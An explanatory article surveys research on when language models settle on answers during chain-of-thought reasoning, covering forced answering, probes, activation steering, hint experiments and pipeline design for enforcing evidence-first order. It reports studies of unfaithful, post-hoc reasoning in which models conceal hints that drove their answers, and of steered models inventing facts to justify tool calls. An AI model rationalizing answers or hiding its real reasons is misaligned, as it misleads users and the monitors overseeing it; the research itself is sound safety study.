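# Enforcing the order of reasoning steps in language models

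## What it means to enforce the order of reasoning steps

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Enforcing the order of its reasoning steps means building the software around the model, or the procedure that picks each word, so that certain steps cannot come before others. People increasingly use these models for work that ends in a judgement, such as a diagnosis or a decision on an application, and they usually want the model to go through the evidence before reaching a conclusion. But a model can settle on an answer early and then write reasoning that supports it, and the finished text may look just like careful deliberation.

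Suppose an insurer uses a model to recommend whether to pay a homeowner's claim for water damage to a kitchen ceiling. The model is given four documents. The claim form describes a pipe that burst overnight. The policy covers sudden bursts but excludes slow leaks. A builder's estimate prices the repair. According to the second page of the plumber's report, the joint had been corroding and dripping for months. Anyone who stops after reading the claim form and the estimate will want to pay, but the plumber's report and the policy's exclusion together point to refusal.

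### One token at a time

Language models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the basic loop. The model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In symbols, the model computes P(w_i | w_<i), the probability of token i given every token before it. Tokens after position i do not exist yet, so they cannot affect this probability. The model's context is all the text available to the model in one call: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any documents, and whatever the model has already written in that call.

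This matters for an answer that comes first. Call the question and documents x, the reasoning r and the answer a. A model that opens with "Pay the claim" and then gives its grounds produces a from P(a | x), and afterwards r from P(r | x, a). The explanation can depend on the answer, but the answer cannot depend on an explanation that nobody has written yet. It is not a blind guess, since the network has processed all four documents before the first word appears, and for an easy question that internal computation may be enough. But anything the model works out in writing about the corroded joint comes too late to change the recommendation. (This holds for models that write from left to right. Diffusion language models, as *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) explains, can fill in the positions of a text in other orders.)

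A model's chain of thought is the step-by-step text it writes before or with its answer. If the model reasons first, it draws the reasoning r from P(r | x) and then the answer a from P(a | x, r), so the answer can depend on the reasoning. But P(a | x, r) can still be almost the same for every chain of thought the model is likely to write, and then the reasoning has almost no effect on the answer.

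An answer can also influence the reasoning written before it. As the network processes the documents, it computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, which may already encode "pay" before any reasoning appears. The network uses these activations to compute later tokens, so an answer that exists only internally can influence which facts appear in the chain of thought. The model might then discuss the claim form, the policy and the estimate in the correct order, cite the plumber's report as proof that the pipe failed, and recommend payment.

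*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for reasoning text that a model writes to support an answer that something else has already fixed. This is more commonly called rationalization. Faithful reasoning is text that reflects what actually determined the answer.

Early commitment is a narrower idea that concerns only timing. A model has committed early when its answer no longer changes, although the model is still reasoning or evidence is still to come. The answer may still be right, and the argument written after it may be valid. *Drop the Act* (2026) similarly separates temporal faithfulness, which is whether the model stops writing once its answer is recoverable, from logical faithfulness, which is whether the written premises entail the answer. Either can hold without the other. For example, a valid proof can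 continue long after the answer was recoverable.

Researchers have measured early commitment mainly with two tools. The first is forced answering, in which they cut the reasoning off at a chosen point and make the model answer at once. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this after every sentence of the reasoning, which gives a running record of the answer. The second is a probe, a simple classifier that extracts information, such as the coming answer, from the model's activations. Either tool can pick up an answer that the model later abandons. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore defines commitment as beginning only at the point from which every later forced answer is correct.

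### Instructions and constraints

The insurer can write "weigh all four documents, then decide" into the prompt, and a capable model will usually comply, but the instruction doesn't guarantee that order. It shifts the probabilities of the next tokens without ruling any out. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), a guide to the company's coding agent, advises developers against relying on an instruction for anything that must never happen. The model follows such a rule most of the time, but it can break it in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains hostile text.

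Another weakness of instructions about reasoning is that a model can break them without it showing in the output. Anyone can see that the model skipped ahead if its recommendation opens with "Pay". But if the model reaches a conclusion first and then writes four tidy paragraphs, one per document, each slanted towards that conclusion, it appears to have followed the instructions.

A constraint applies whether or not the model would comply without it. It can be built into the decoder, the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities. At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break a required format. The constraint can also be built into ordinary code around the model. That code chooses the next call, assembles its context, and carries out or refuses the actions the model requests. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* draws a related distinction between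 workflows, in which predefined code paths direct the models and tools, and agents, in which the model directs its own process.

The same rule can be placed in the prompt or in the backend software. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026), which deals with voice agents for debt collection, describes a file format that specifies which layers enforce each rule: the prompt, the reward used in training, the backend software or the session. In its example procedure, one rule requires the agent to confirm the caller's name before using a tool that looks up their account. In the prompt, this rule is an instruction that the model may not follow, whereas the backend blocks the tool until the caller has confirmed their name.

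Code can enforce only what it can test. A program can easily check that a field called "evidence" comes before a field called "decision", but checking that the text in the first field weighs any evidence is much harder. A field containing only the word "reviewed", repeated four times, would pass the order check. A developer can have another model judge the text, but the result is then less certain. Claude Code's hooks, which are automatic checks that run at set moments in a session, can use either a fixed script or a model. Anthropic describes the trigger as deterministic in every case, but when a model does the checking, the result depends on that model's judgement.

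The insurer can enforce "evidence first" as three different requirements. The order of writing determines which text comes first. The order of access determines what information a stage has access to. A stage is one model call, or one phase of a program, with a fixed task and a fixed set of inputs. The order of action determines which steps the system must finish before it may take others. A system can meet any one of these requirements and fail the other two.

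### The order of writing

The insurer could require the model to fill in a form with five fields, four for notes on each of the four documents and the last for the recommendation. If the decoder enforces the form, the model cannot write "pay" in the last field until it has written something in the other four. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for one such service, says that fields will come out in the order the developer defined them if the developer marks them all as required.

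Output formats of this sort fix the order of writing. Decoding rules can do the same without a set format, by controlling when the answer's tokens may appear. Another method is a reasoning channel, a marked part of the output, often hidden from the user, where the model reasons before giving its visible answer. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, stresses that the channel contains ordinary text between special markers. A parser sends that text to a separate stream. The model learns in training to keep its scratch work in the channel, so the separation is enforced less strictly than a grammar would enforce it, although some software inserts the opening marker itself to ensure that the model starts there.

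All of these arrangements guarantee that the notes on the four documents are in the context when the model writes its recommendation, but they don't control what shaped the notes. If the activations encoded "pay" from the claim form onwards, the model can complete all four fields in the required order and still fill them with reasons for paying.

### The order of access

A separate call changes this because the program assembles a new context for it. The new call has no access to the earlier call's conclusion unless that context contains it, and the activations that encoded "pay" do not carry over. Only text passes from one call to the next, and the developer controls which text.

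In the insurer's system, one call could receive only the plumber's report and the question "How long had this joint been leaking?" It would not see the homeowner's account of a burst pipe or the draft recommendation, so it could not shape its answer to fit either one. Sending subquestions to separate calls enforces the order in which information is seen, and so does an evidence check that cannot see the tentative answer. Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026) describe such a check for medical agents in *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*. Their checking call reads the patient's case and the outputs of the diagnostic tools but not the answering model's hypothesis, so it cannot favour evidence for agreeing with that hypothesis. They compare this to a court in which the judge rules on admissibility and the jury hears only the evidence the judge admits. In *RegenHarness* (2026), control software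 for robots applies the same rule to the stage that verifies whether a task succeeded, by removing every record that originates from the planner's conclusion.

Running two calls in sequence does not by itself enforce the order of reasoning steps. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) compares two pipelines for images accompanied by text that may be false. In both, a first call describes the image and a second call uses the text to settle the answer. The pipelines differ only in whether the first call also receives the text. Both write the description before the answer, but only the pipeline that withholds the text from the first call ensures that the model has access to the image before the text.

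A drawback of withholding information is that a stage cannot use what it does not receive. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) study pipelines in which each later stage reads only what the previous stage wrote. Suppose the insurer's first call condenses the plumber's report to "joint failed, replaced". The call that applies the policy then has no record of the months of corrosion, so it will recommend payment even if it applies the policy correctly to what it received. Splitting the work keeps one call's conclusion out of another's context, but each call can still commit to a conclusion early within its own task.

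### The order of action

Many systems let a model request tool calls, in which software carries out an operation such as a search, a booking or a payment. In such a system, the insurer can install a gate, a check outside the answering call that blocks an answer or action until a condition holds. The model can request the payment at any time, but the gate blocks it until the log shows that the system has opened the plumber's report.

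Gates on tool calls enforce the order of actions by allowing a call at some steps and blocking it at others. *MENTOR* (2026) presents a gate built from written manuals. In its business trip example, the manual allows the agent to book a flight at step 5 but not at step 2. Submitting an answer is also an action that can be gated, but the condition is harder to state because someone has to define when the evidence is enough. For diagnosis, *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) defines this as the earliest turn at which the accumulated evidence is enough to identify the correct condition among ten candidates, and annotators mark that turn for each case. An insurer has no such annotation for a new claim, so it would have to use a cruder rule, such as requiring the model to open all four documents first.

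Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, distinguish a gate from weaker uses of the same information. A system can show the model a record of finished and unfinished steps as a checklist. It can turn the record into a directive at each turn, which the model is "free to disobey". Or it can act as a gate and refuse any action that conflicts with the record. Drawing on older work on security monitors, they note that a gate can refuse an action but cannot force one. If the model never requests the plumber's report, the gate will block the payment indefinitely. If the model does open all four documents, the gate cannot detect whether it considered them or had already settled on "pay" before opening them.

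The three kinds of order also differ in what a monitor, a person or model that reads another model's reasoning or actions to find problems, can check. With an enforced form, the monitor knows that the notes came before the recommendation, but still has to judge from their wording whether they are faithful. With separate calls, it can check the log to confirm that the input to the call that read the plumber's report didn't include the draft recommendation, which takes no interpretation. With a gate, it can compare the time the system opened each document with the time of the payment.

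## When the answer settles during a chain of thought

Forcing a model to answer at successive points in its chain of thought shows when its answer stops changing. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the second half of the reasoning did not alter it.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. The researchers gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, made the model answer at that point, and compared this answer with the one it gave after the whole chain. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

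Reasoning can change an answer without improving it. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, the answer depended on the later sentences of the chain of thought more than it did on any other question set except AQuA, but reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

### A trajectory of answers

Datta and colleagues applied the method mainly to Qwen3, a family of open-weight models that write their reasoning between two markers before they answer. After each sentence of reasoning, they inserted the closing marker and the opening of an answer. For multiple-choice questions, this opening was the start of a form field called "answer", so the next token had to be an option letter, and they recorded the most probable one. A chain of n sentences gives n + 1 answers, A_0 to A_n, where A_0 is the answer before any reasoning.

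Suppose a chain of six sentences gives the answers C, C, B, C, D, D, D, where A_i is the answer after i sentences and A_0 is the answer before the first. The last switch, t*, is the largest i for which A_i differs from A_{i+1}. Neighbouring answers differ at i = 1, 2 and 3, so t* = 3. The answer becomes D after the fourth sentence and stays D, so sentences five and six come after the last switch. If the answer never changes, t* is −1 by convention.

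The detour to B lasts only one sentence. Datta and colleagues call this a transient flip, and they found two to five of them in a typical Qwen3 chain on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, though fewer in the largest model. They regard such flips as noise and remove them with a smoothing rule called hold-for-k, which accepts a new answer only once it has appeared k times in a row and keeps the old answer until then. Taking the first answer as the starting value, the rule gives:

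| Sentences written | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | C | B | C | D | D | D |
| Smoothed, k = 2 | C | C | C | C | C | D | D |
| Smoothed, k = 3 | C | C | C | C | C | C | D |

With k = 2, B disappears and the number of switches falls from three to one. The switch to D also moves one sentence later, because the rule counts it only at the second D. The rule uses only the sentences written so far, so a program could apply it while the model is still writing.

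Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote about 760 more tokens on average after the last change. Both figures are averages over four very different tasks. In the raw trajectories, the answer changed on 41% of multiple-choice questions and 81% of mathematics problems with numeric answers (76.5% after smoothing). The overall rate is low partly because the mathematics set had 500 problems, while each of the other tasks had 1,000 queries.

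In the tool-selection task, the model had to pick one tool from a list. Across four sizes of Qwen3, the model named the same tool before any reasoning and after each sentence of reasoning in 96% to 99% of cases. Making these models reason first would seldom have changed their choice. However, the tools took no arguments, so the result doesn't cover what arguments a model would give a tool. When Qwen3-4B had to write a search query, the query changed in 47% of its trajectories.

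Answers changed more often on harder questions. Datta and colleagues also used Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond, two sets of expert-level questions, and problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. On these, the answer changed at least once in 61% to 73% of queries. Even so, 16% to 50% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change, and smoothing raised that range to 33% to 67%.

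### What stopping early costs

If the later text doesn't change the answer, a program could cut it off and save the expense. The difficulty is that nobody knows which switch was the last until the chain has finished. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict, from the model's activations after each sentence, whether the current forced answer already matched the final one. The program stops the model once the probe's score passes a threshold, and a lower threshold saves more tokens but stops more chains too soon. For comparison, they also stopped chains at random. These are some of the results for Qwen3-4B, with probes trained separately for each task:

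| Task | Stopping rule | Reasoning tokens saved | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Random | 513 (40%) | 4.5 |
| Multiple choice | Probe | 483 (38%) | 1.4 |
| Multiple choice | Probe, lower threshold | 711 (55%) | 4.1 |
| Multiple choice | Probe, all reasoning cut | 1,283 (100%) | 14.6 |
| Numeric answer | Random | 952 (47%) | 21.8 |
| Numeric answer | Probe | 836 (41%) | 2.6 |
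| Numeric answer | Probe, lower threshold | 1,064 (52%) | 9.0 |
| Numeric answer | Probe, all reasoning cut | 2,030 (100%) | 60.3 |

The probe can remove about two fifths of the reasoning with little loss in performance. Beyond that, losses on the mathematics problems rise quickly, and without any reasoning the model loses 60 points. So in most of these chains, the answer depends on a long stretch of reasoning but not on the stretch that follows it.

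Stopping early could also improve accuracy by catching the model before it abandons a right answer. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) measured the largest possible gain, using a hypothetical rule that knows the correct answer and stops each chain at its best moment. On competition mathematics, this rule would have raised accuracy by 1.8 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.5 points for one with 7 billion. None of the 44 usable rules they tried on the smaller model improved accuracy while also saving tokens.

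### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which the answer settles. They also forced an answer after every sentence, but they tracked the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the first token of its preferred answer. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises confidence the most. In chains from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, confidence mostly stayed near its starting level and then jumped, and the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest.

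The boundary's position depended mainly on the model family. Google's gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens, while gpt-oss-20b needed 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, many chains included other answers that the model assigned some confidence and then dropped. After it, the final answer's probability stayed high, even though the model kept questioning and rechecking that answer in the text. Sentences starting with words such as "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it, so a monitor cannot use these words to determine whether the answer has settled.

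Scalena and colleagues then tested whether the two parts of the chain mattered to the answer. They took gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME and introduced small errors into some of the numbers, either before the boundary, with the rest of the chain removed, or after it, with the whole chain kept. With a fifth of the numbers altered, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when the errors came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after. With half altered, the figures were 27% and 72%.

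Scalena and colleagues conclude that the steps before the boundary shape the answer and the steps after it have little to no effect. The first claim is well supported, but the second is weaker because when the errors came after the boundary, the model could still read an undamaged copy of the working that had led to its answer. Altering half of the later numbers also changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model uses some of that text when it answers. Scalena and colleagues caution that the later steps may serve purposes their test cannot detect, such as adjusting the model's confidence or preparing for follow-up questions.

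Their sample also differs from Datta and colleagues'. They dropped every chain where the model was already right without reasoning, and every chain where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The boundary therefore describes problems where reasoning clearly helped. On those problems, the answer was not fixed at the start but still often settled long before the text ended.

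### Answers that build up step by step

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found that two older Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, rarely had the right answer early in their reasoning. Garcia gave them 200 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, cut each model's reasoning after each step and asked for the answer. The smaller model was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the full chain. The larger model was right 2%, 8%, 14% and 49% of the time at the same points. Each model already had the right answer after the first step on fewer than 5% of the problems it eventually solved. Garcia concludes that these models compute the answer as they write.

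Garcia mainly examines a flaw in tests that damage part of a chain and measure how much accuracy falls. Many benchmark solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia damaged the last third of such solutions, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 97% to 21%, while damage to the first or middle third had no effect. The drop came mostly from damage to the written answer rather than to the reasoning before it. When he removed the answer line and kept the reasoning, damage to the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points, and damage to the middle third lowered it most, by about 6 points.

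He also left the reasoning correct and put a wrong answer in the final line. The 7-billion-parameter model gave the wrong answer every time. A 32-billion-parameter model did so in 1% of cases, so the effect may be weak in larger models.

Garcia presents this as a re-test of the corruption method used by Lanham and colleagues, who also inserted mistakes into chains of thought. They let the model rewrite everything after the mistake, whereas Garcia damaged steps in a finished solution, so his result is more a warning about such tests in general than a refutation of their findings. The warning may also apply to the commitment boundary. AIME answers are whole numbers, and the boundary sentence may well state the answer, so altering numbers up to and including that sentence could damage the written answer as well as the working behind it.

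### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less about arithmetic than their titles suggest. A model cannot settle on an answer it cannot yet work out, and Garcia's models solved only 1.5% of the problems without reasoning. Qwen3-4B also depended heavily on its reasoning for numeric answers, and those answers usually changed as it reasoned. Models often settle on an answer early when they can do well without writing out their reasoning, as with school science questions or choosing a tool.

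The models also differ in how much they write. Garcia's wrote a few steps before answering, which leaves little room for text after the answer has settled. The Qwen3 models wrote more than a thousand tokens on typical multiple-choice and mathematics questions, so a chain can contain all the necessary working and still continue for hundreds of tokens.

Another reason is that each study defines "early" differently. Take the trajectory C, C, B, C, D, D, D again and suppose that D is correct. By Datta and colleagues' measure, the last two of the six sentences came after the answer had settled. Garcia counts a chain as committing early only if the right answer was available after the first step, so this chain doesn't qualify. He also doesn't count cases where a model immediately settles on a wrong answer and stays there, which would worry an insurer most.

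*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) measures when sixteen models settled on an answer across four sets of questions. It defines the time of commitment as the fraction of the chain after which one answer keeps a probability of at least 80%. About 64% of the variance in that time was within a single model working on a single set of questions, and the rest came from differences between models, between tasks and between their combinations. The choice of questions could therefore matter a good deal, and an average such as "the midpoint of the chain" is a poor guide to when the answer settled in any particular case.

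### What a settled answer does and does not imply

A stable answer may have been right from the start. The model tested by Lanham and colleagues scored 96% on the easier of the ARC benchmark's two sets of science questions, with or without reasoning, so the reasoning had little to correct. This cannot explain most of the stable answers on Humanity's Last Exam, where the model tested by Datta and colleagues was right on only 5.2% of questions but never changed its answer on 39.2%. Even if every correct answer was stable, the model must have kept the same wrong answer throughout on at least 34% of the questions.

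Most of these experiments use exam questions, which have no body of evidence to weigh. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the insurer's case because it studies models that read news articles and forecast an event. When the models were forced to answer before any reasoning, they mostly gave the same answer that they gave after reasoning, and reasoning made the forecasts only slightly more accurate. The models had all the articles in their context from the beginning, so they could draw on all of them even when forecasting before the written reasoning.

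Forced answering also puts the model in an unusual situation, because the closing marker arrives in the middle of an argument and the model must answer. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that this pushes the model to commit to an answer it might have kept deliberating over. The forced answer is also not a pure reading of an earlier state. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which compares the method with probes and monitors, points out that the model runs a few more times before the answer appears and can combine information from the preceding text as it does so.

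Zhou and colleagues distinguish π_t, the probability that the answer is right if the model stops at step t, from Φ_t, the probability that its final answer will be right if it continues. Stopping improves accuracy only when π_t is greater than Φ_t. For example, if two chains both have a Φ_t of 50%, stopping helps the one with a π_t of 75% and harms the one with a π_t of 25%.

They showed how much the two can differ by planting a false correction. At 90 points where the 1.5-billion-parameter model already had the right answer, they inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to notice an error and named a wrong answer instead. When forced to answer immediately, the model was right in 32% of cases and gave the planted answer in 64%. When it was allowed to continue, further reasoning corrected most of these errors, and it finished with the right answer in 94% of cases, almost the same as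 without the planted sentence. A forced answer can therefore be little more than a copy of the last candidate in the text, much as Garcia's models copied the final line.

Late reasoning helped in ordinary chains too. Zhou and colleagues followed the chains that were still running between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, and found that the accuracy of forced answers rose by 8.5 points for the smaller model and 20 points for the larger one. The usual graphs don't show this gain because easy problems finish first, leaving harder ones, so accuracy among the unfinished chains falls even while their answers improve.

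Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues instead let the model continue several times from each point and count the answers it reaches. This avoids the forced marker, but it measures how predictable the final answer is rather than whether the model can already give it. If a model reliably calculates 17 × 24, nearly every continuation will end at 408, even from a point before the model has worked anything out. Sampling would then put the time of commitment at the very beginning, while forced answering would put it later, once the model could give 408 without further work.

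Accurately measuring that a model settled on its answer early does not show that its explanation is a rationalization. The insurer's model might process all four documents before writing a word, reach "refuse" because of the months of corrosion, and then write an explanation that cites the corrosion. The explanation would give the real reason for the answer, even though the answer never changed during the writing. Lanham and colleagues likewise note that reasoning can be faithful or unfaithful whether it is written before or after the conclusion. *Drop the Act* accordingly treats causal faithfulness, meaning whether the visible steps caused the model's internal computation, separately from whether the text continues after the answer is available.

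To detect rationalization, researchers have to change what determines the answer and see whether the explanation changes with it. Sarfati and colleagues did this by removing articles from the forecasting prompt. In 23% of the cases where a removal had a large effect on the forecast, the reasoning did not reflect the change, so it did not show how much the article mattered. Cox and colleagues instead alter the early answer by changing the activations that encode it, then examine the reasoning the model writes.

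## How an early answer shapes the reasoning written after it

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) changed what determined models' answers by adding features to the prompt that favoured a particular option. The models switched to that option, but their explanations did not mention the features. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) recounts that later models that reason at length mentioned hints only 25% to 39% of the time when they had demonstrably used them.

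Suppose the insurer's file contains a note that a manager expects the claim to be paid. The note could lead the model to settle on "pay" before it writes anything, which would make the reasoning a rationalization. Or it could bias each step of the reasoning slightly, until the steps lead to "pay". The finished text might look the same either way, so researchers have also examined and altered models' activations.

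### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues studied two sizes of Gemma 2 and three of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Developers had trained all five models to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Each model answered four sets of yes-or-no questions. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the model's activations at the colon, the last token before the reasoning.

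They built the probe from average activations at a given layer of the network. Let μ_yes be the average over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and μ_no the average over those it answered "no". The difference, w = μ_yes − μ_no, is a direction in activation space. The probe scores a new question by how closely the model's activations on it point along w. The usual measure of such a probe is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

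| Question | Probe AUC across the five models | Gemma 2 9B accuracy without reasoning | Gemma 2 9B accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Is the statement plausible, given the clues? | 0.688–0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

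The probe worked best on the questions where reasoning helped least. On the logic questions in the last row, the models seem to work out much of the answer as they write, so a probe has less to find beforehand. But even a perfect AUC would show only that the activations contain the answer, not that the model uses it.

### Pushing the answer the other way

Cox and colleagues therefore changed the activations, a method called steering. At every token after the prompt, they added αw to the activation x. A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". On questions that the model had answered correctly, they pushed it towards the wrong answer with increasing strength.

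Any large disturbance might make a model guess, which would change about half of its answers to yes-or-no questions. To control for this, the researchers also pushed with the same strength in random directions at right angles to w. In every combination of model and task, pushing along w changed more answers than pushing in the random directions. The gap was widest in the largest model of each family.

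The reasoning changed as well. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to support its wrong answer. Another restated correctly that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. Cox and colleagues call the first fault confabulation and the second non-entailment. They had GPT-5-mini check whether each piece of reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. In a sample of 200 steered responses with wrong answers, it found:

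| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| No false premise | 5 | 40 |
| At least one false premise | 47 | 108 |

The five responses graded as sound must have been misgraded, since every answer in the sample was wrong. When GPT-5-mini graded the same responses again, it gave the same label in 81.5% of cases.

The 47 confabulations look most like rationalization, because the model argued coherently and included the falsehood that the wrong answer needed. Cox and colleagues argue that a model whose reasoning had collapsed could not produce such an argument. But more than half of the responses had both faults, and this share tended to rise with stronger steering. Some of the text was gibberish, so part of the effect of steering was probably damage to the model rather than a defence of the new answer.

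It is also unclear how the steering changed the answer. Cox and colleagues steered at every token, including those that stated the answer, so a model could have reasoned correctly and then been steered into stating the wrong answer. That would explain the non-entailment cases. The confabulations might have arisen differently. When the researchers translated w into words, they found general concepts such as "impossible" rather than answer labels. Strengthening such a concept might first alter a premise, which then leads to a different answer. Stopping the steering just before the answer, which Cox and colleagues leave to future work, would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment does show that a direction present before the reasoning can change both the reasoning and the answer.

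### Steering models trained to reason

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on gpt-oss-20b, a model trained to reason before it answers. Steering changed only slightly more answers than the random directions did, even on the anachronism questions, where the probe's AUC was above 0.9. They suggest that such models compute most of the answer during the reasoning and depend less on any earlier leaning toward one answer.

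Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two benchmarks to study the decision whether to call a tool. A probe applied before the first token of reasoning predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The strongest push reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction of the push. Pushing along a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

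In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play the song. With steering, it noted the same mismatch but used the volume tool as if it could play the song, setting the volume to 100. On one benchmark, steering towards calling a tool reversed 62 of Qwen3-4B's 100 decisions. Two other models compared the steered and unsteered responses and agreed on how to classify 58 of these reversals. In 53, Qwen3-4B had invented facts, default values or user intentions, and in the other 5 it had acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. When steered away from calling a tool, the models more often hesitated or wavered.

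The strongest push towards a tool reversed more of Qwen3-4B's decisions on that benchmark when the model reasoned first (62%) than when it didn't (29%), possibly because a longer response gives the push more tokens to act on.

The failure with gpt-oss-20b may have a technical cause. That model is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique. The results also may not carry over to problems that a model has to work out in writing, because the experiments with forced answers showed that models seldom revise their choice of tool while reasoning.

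### Hints that favour one option

A hint is a gentler intervention than steering and closer to ordinary use. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier reply in which the model had already named an option, or a data tag labelled as the correct choice. The earlier reply was the most effective hint, and the tag was the least effective.

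Mirtaheri and Belkin call a response motivated if the model chooses the hinted option with the hint but another option without it. A response is aligned if the model chooses the hinted option both times, and resistant if it chooses the same other option both times. A monitor that sees only the response written with the hint cannot easily tell motivated from aligned, because both end in the hinted option. For the expert and tag hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin also removed responses containing words such as "expert" or "hint", which might have revealed the hint's influence.

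They trained probes to separate motivated from aligned responses and compared them with GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt, the whole reasoning and the answer. Probes applied before the model wrote anything did about as well as this monitor. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama. It was harder to pick out motivated responses in advance from all the others, including the resistant ones, with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.82.

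This comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on many labelled examples of each type of hint, while GPT-5-nano, a small model, received only a description of the hint and the task. A stronger or specially trained monitor might find more in the text.

A probe that predicts a hint will succeed may be detecting that the model is easily swayed on that question, not that its answer is already fixed. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) found that how easily a model is swayed depends largely on the question and the suggested option. They told three small reasoning models that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was right. Each model mostly followed the friend on the same questions on which it followed the dog, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89.

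In one of Mirtaheri and Belkin's tests on Qwen, a probe identified the hinted option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell close to chance (25%) in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. The hint may therefore influence the model again as it approaches its answer.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the text itself carries the bias. They chose 40 questions on which a professor's wrong suggestion made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give that answer. For each question, they took one chain of thought that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They copied its opening sentences into a prompt without the suggestion and had the model continue from there 100 times. They then repeated this with progressively longer portions of the chain.

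The model reached the wrong answer more often as the copied portion got longer, and the increase was usually gradual. Across the collection, the word "wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint biases many small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider.

This result counts against the idea that biased reasoning has no effect on the answer, because the text could mislead a model that had never seen the hint. The original model may still have committed to its answer early, since a skilful rationalization of an answer already chosen would probably also persuade a model reading it for the first time.

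### Early answers without a push or a hint

Experiments with steering and hints show that an early leaning toward an answer can shape the reasoning that follows. But the rates in these experiments depend on how strongly the researchers influenced the model and which questions they chose, so the rates don't measure how often models rationalize in ordinary use.

Cox and colleagues also tested models without steering them, replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis and asking for the answer. This changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The models therefore seldom needed the written reasoning to reach their answers on these tasks, but their explanations could still have been accurate. When the researchers inserted reasoning that implied the opposite answer, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers about anachronisms, so the early answers were not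 fixed.

Jo examined a natural mistake by asking Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. In 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Having it reason before answering barely helped. In one run, it wrote that the car might already be parked near the car wash, but continued without settling where the car was.

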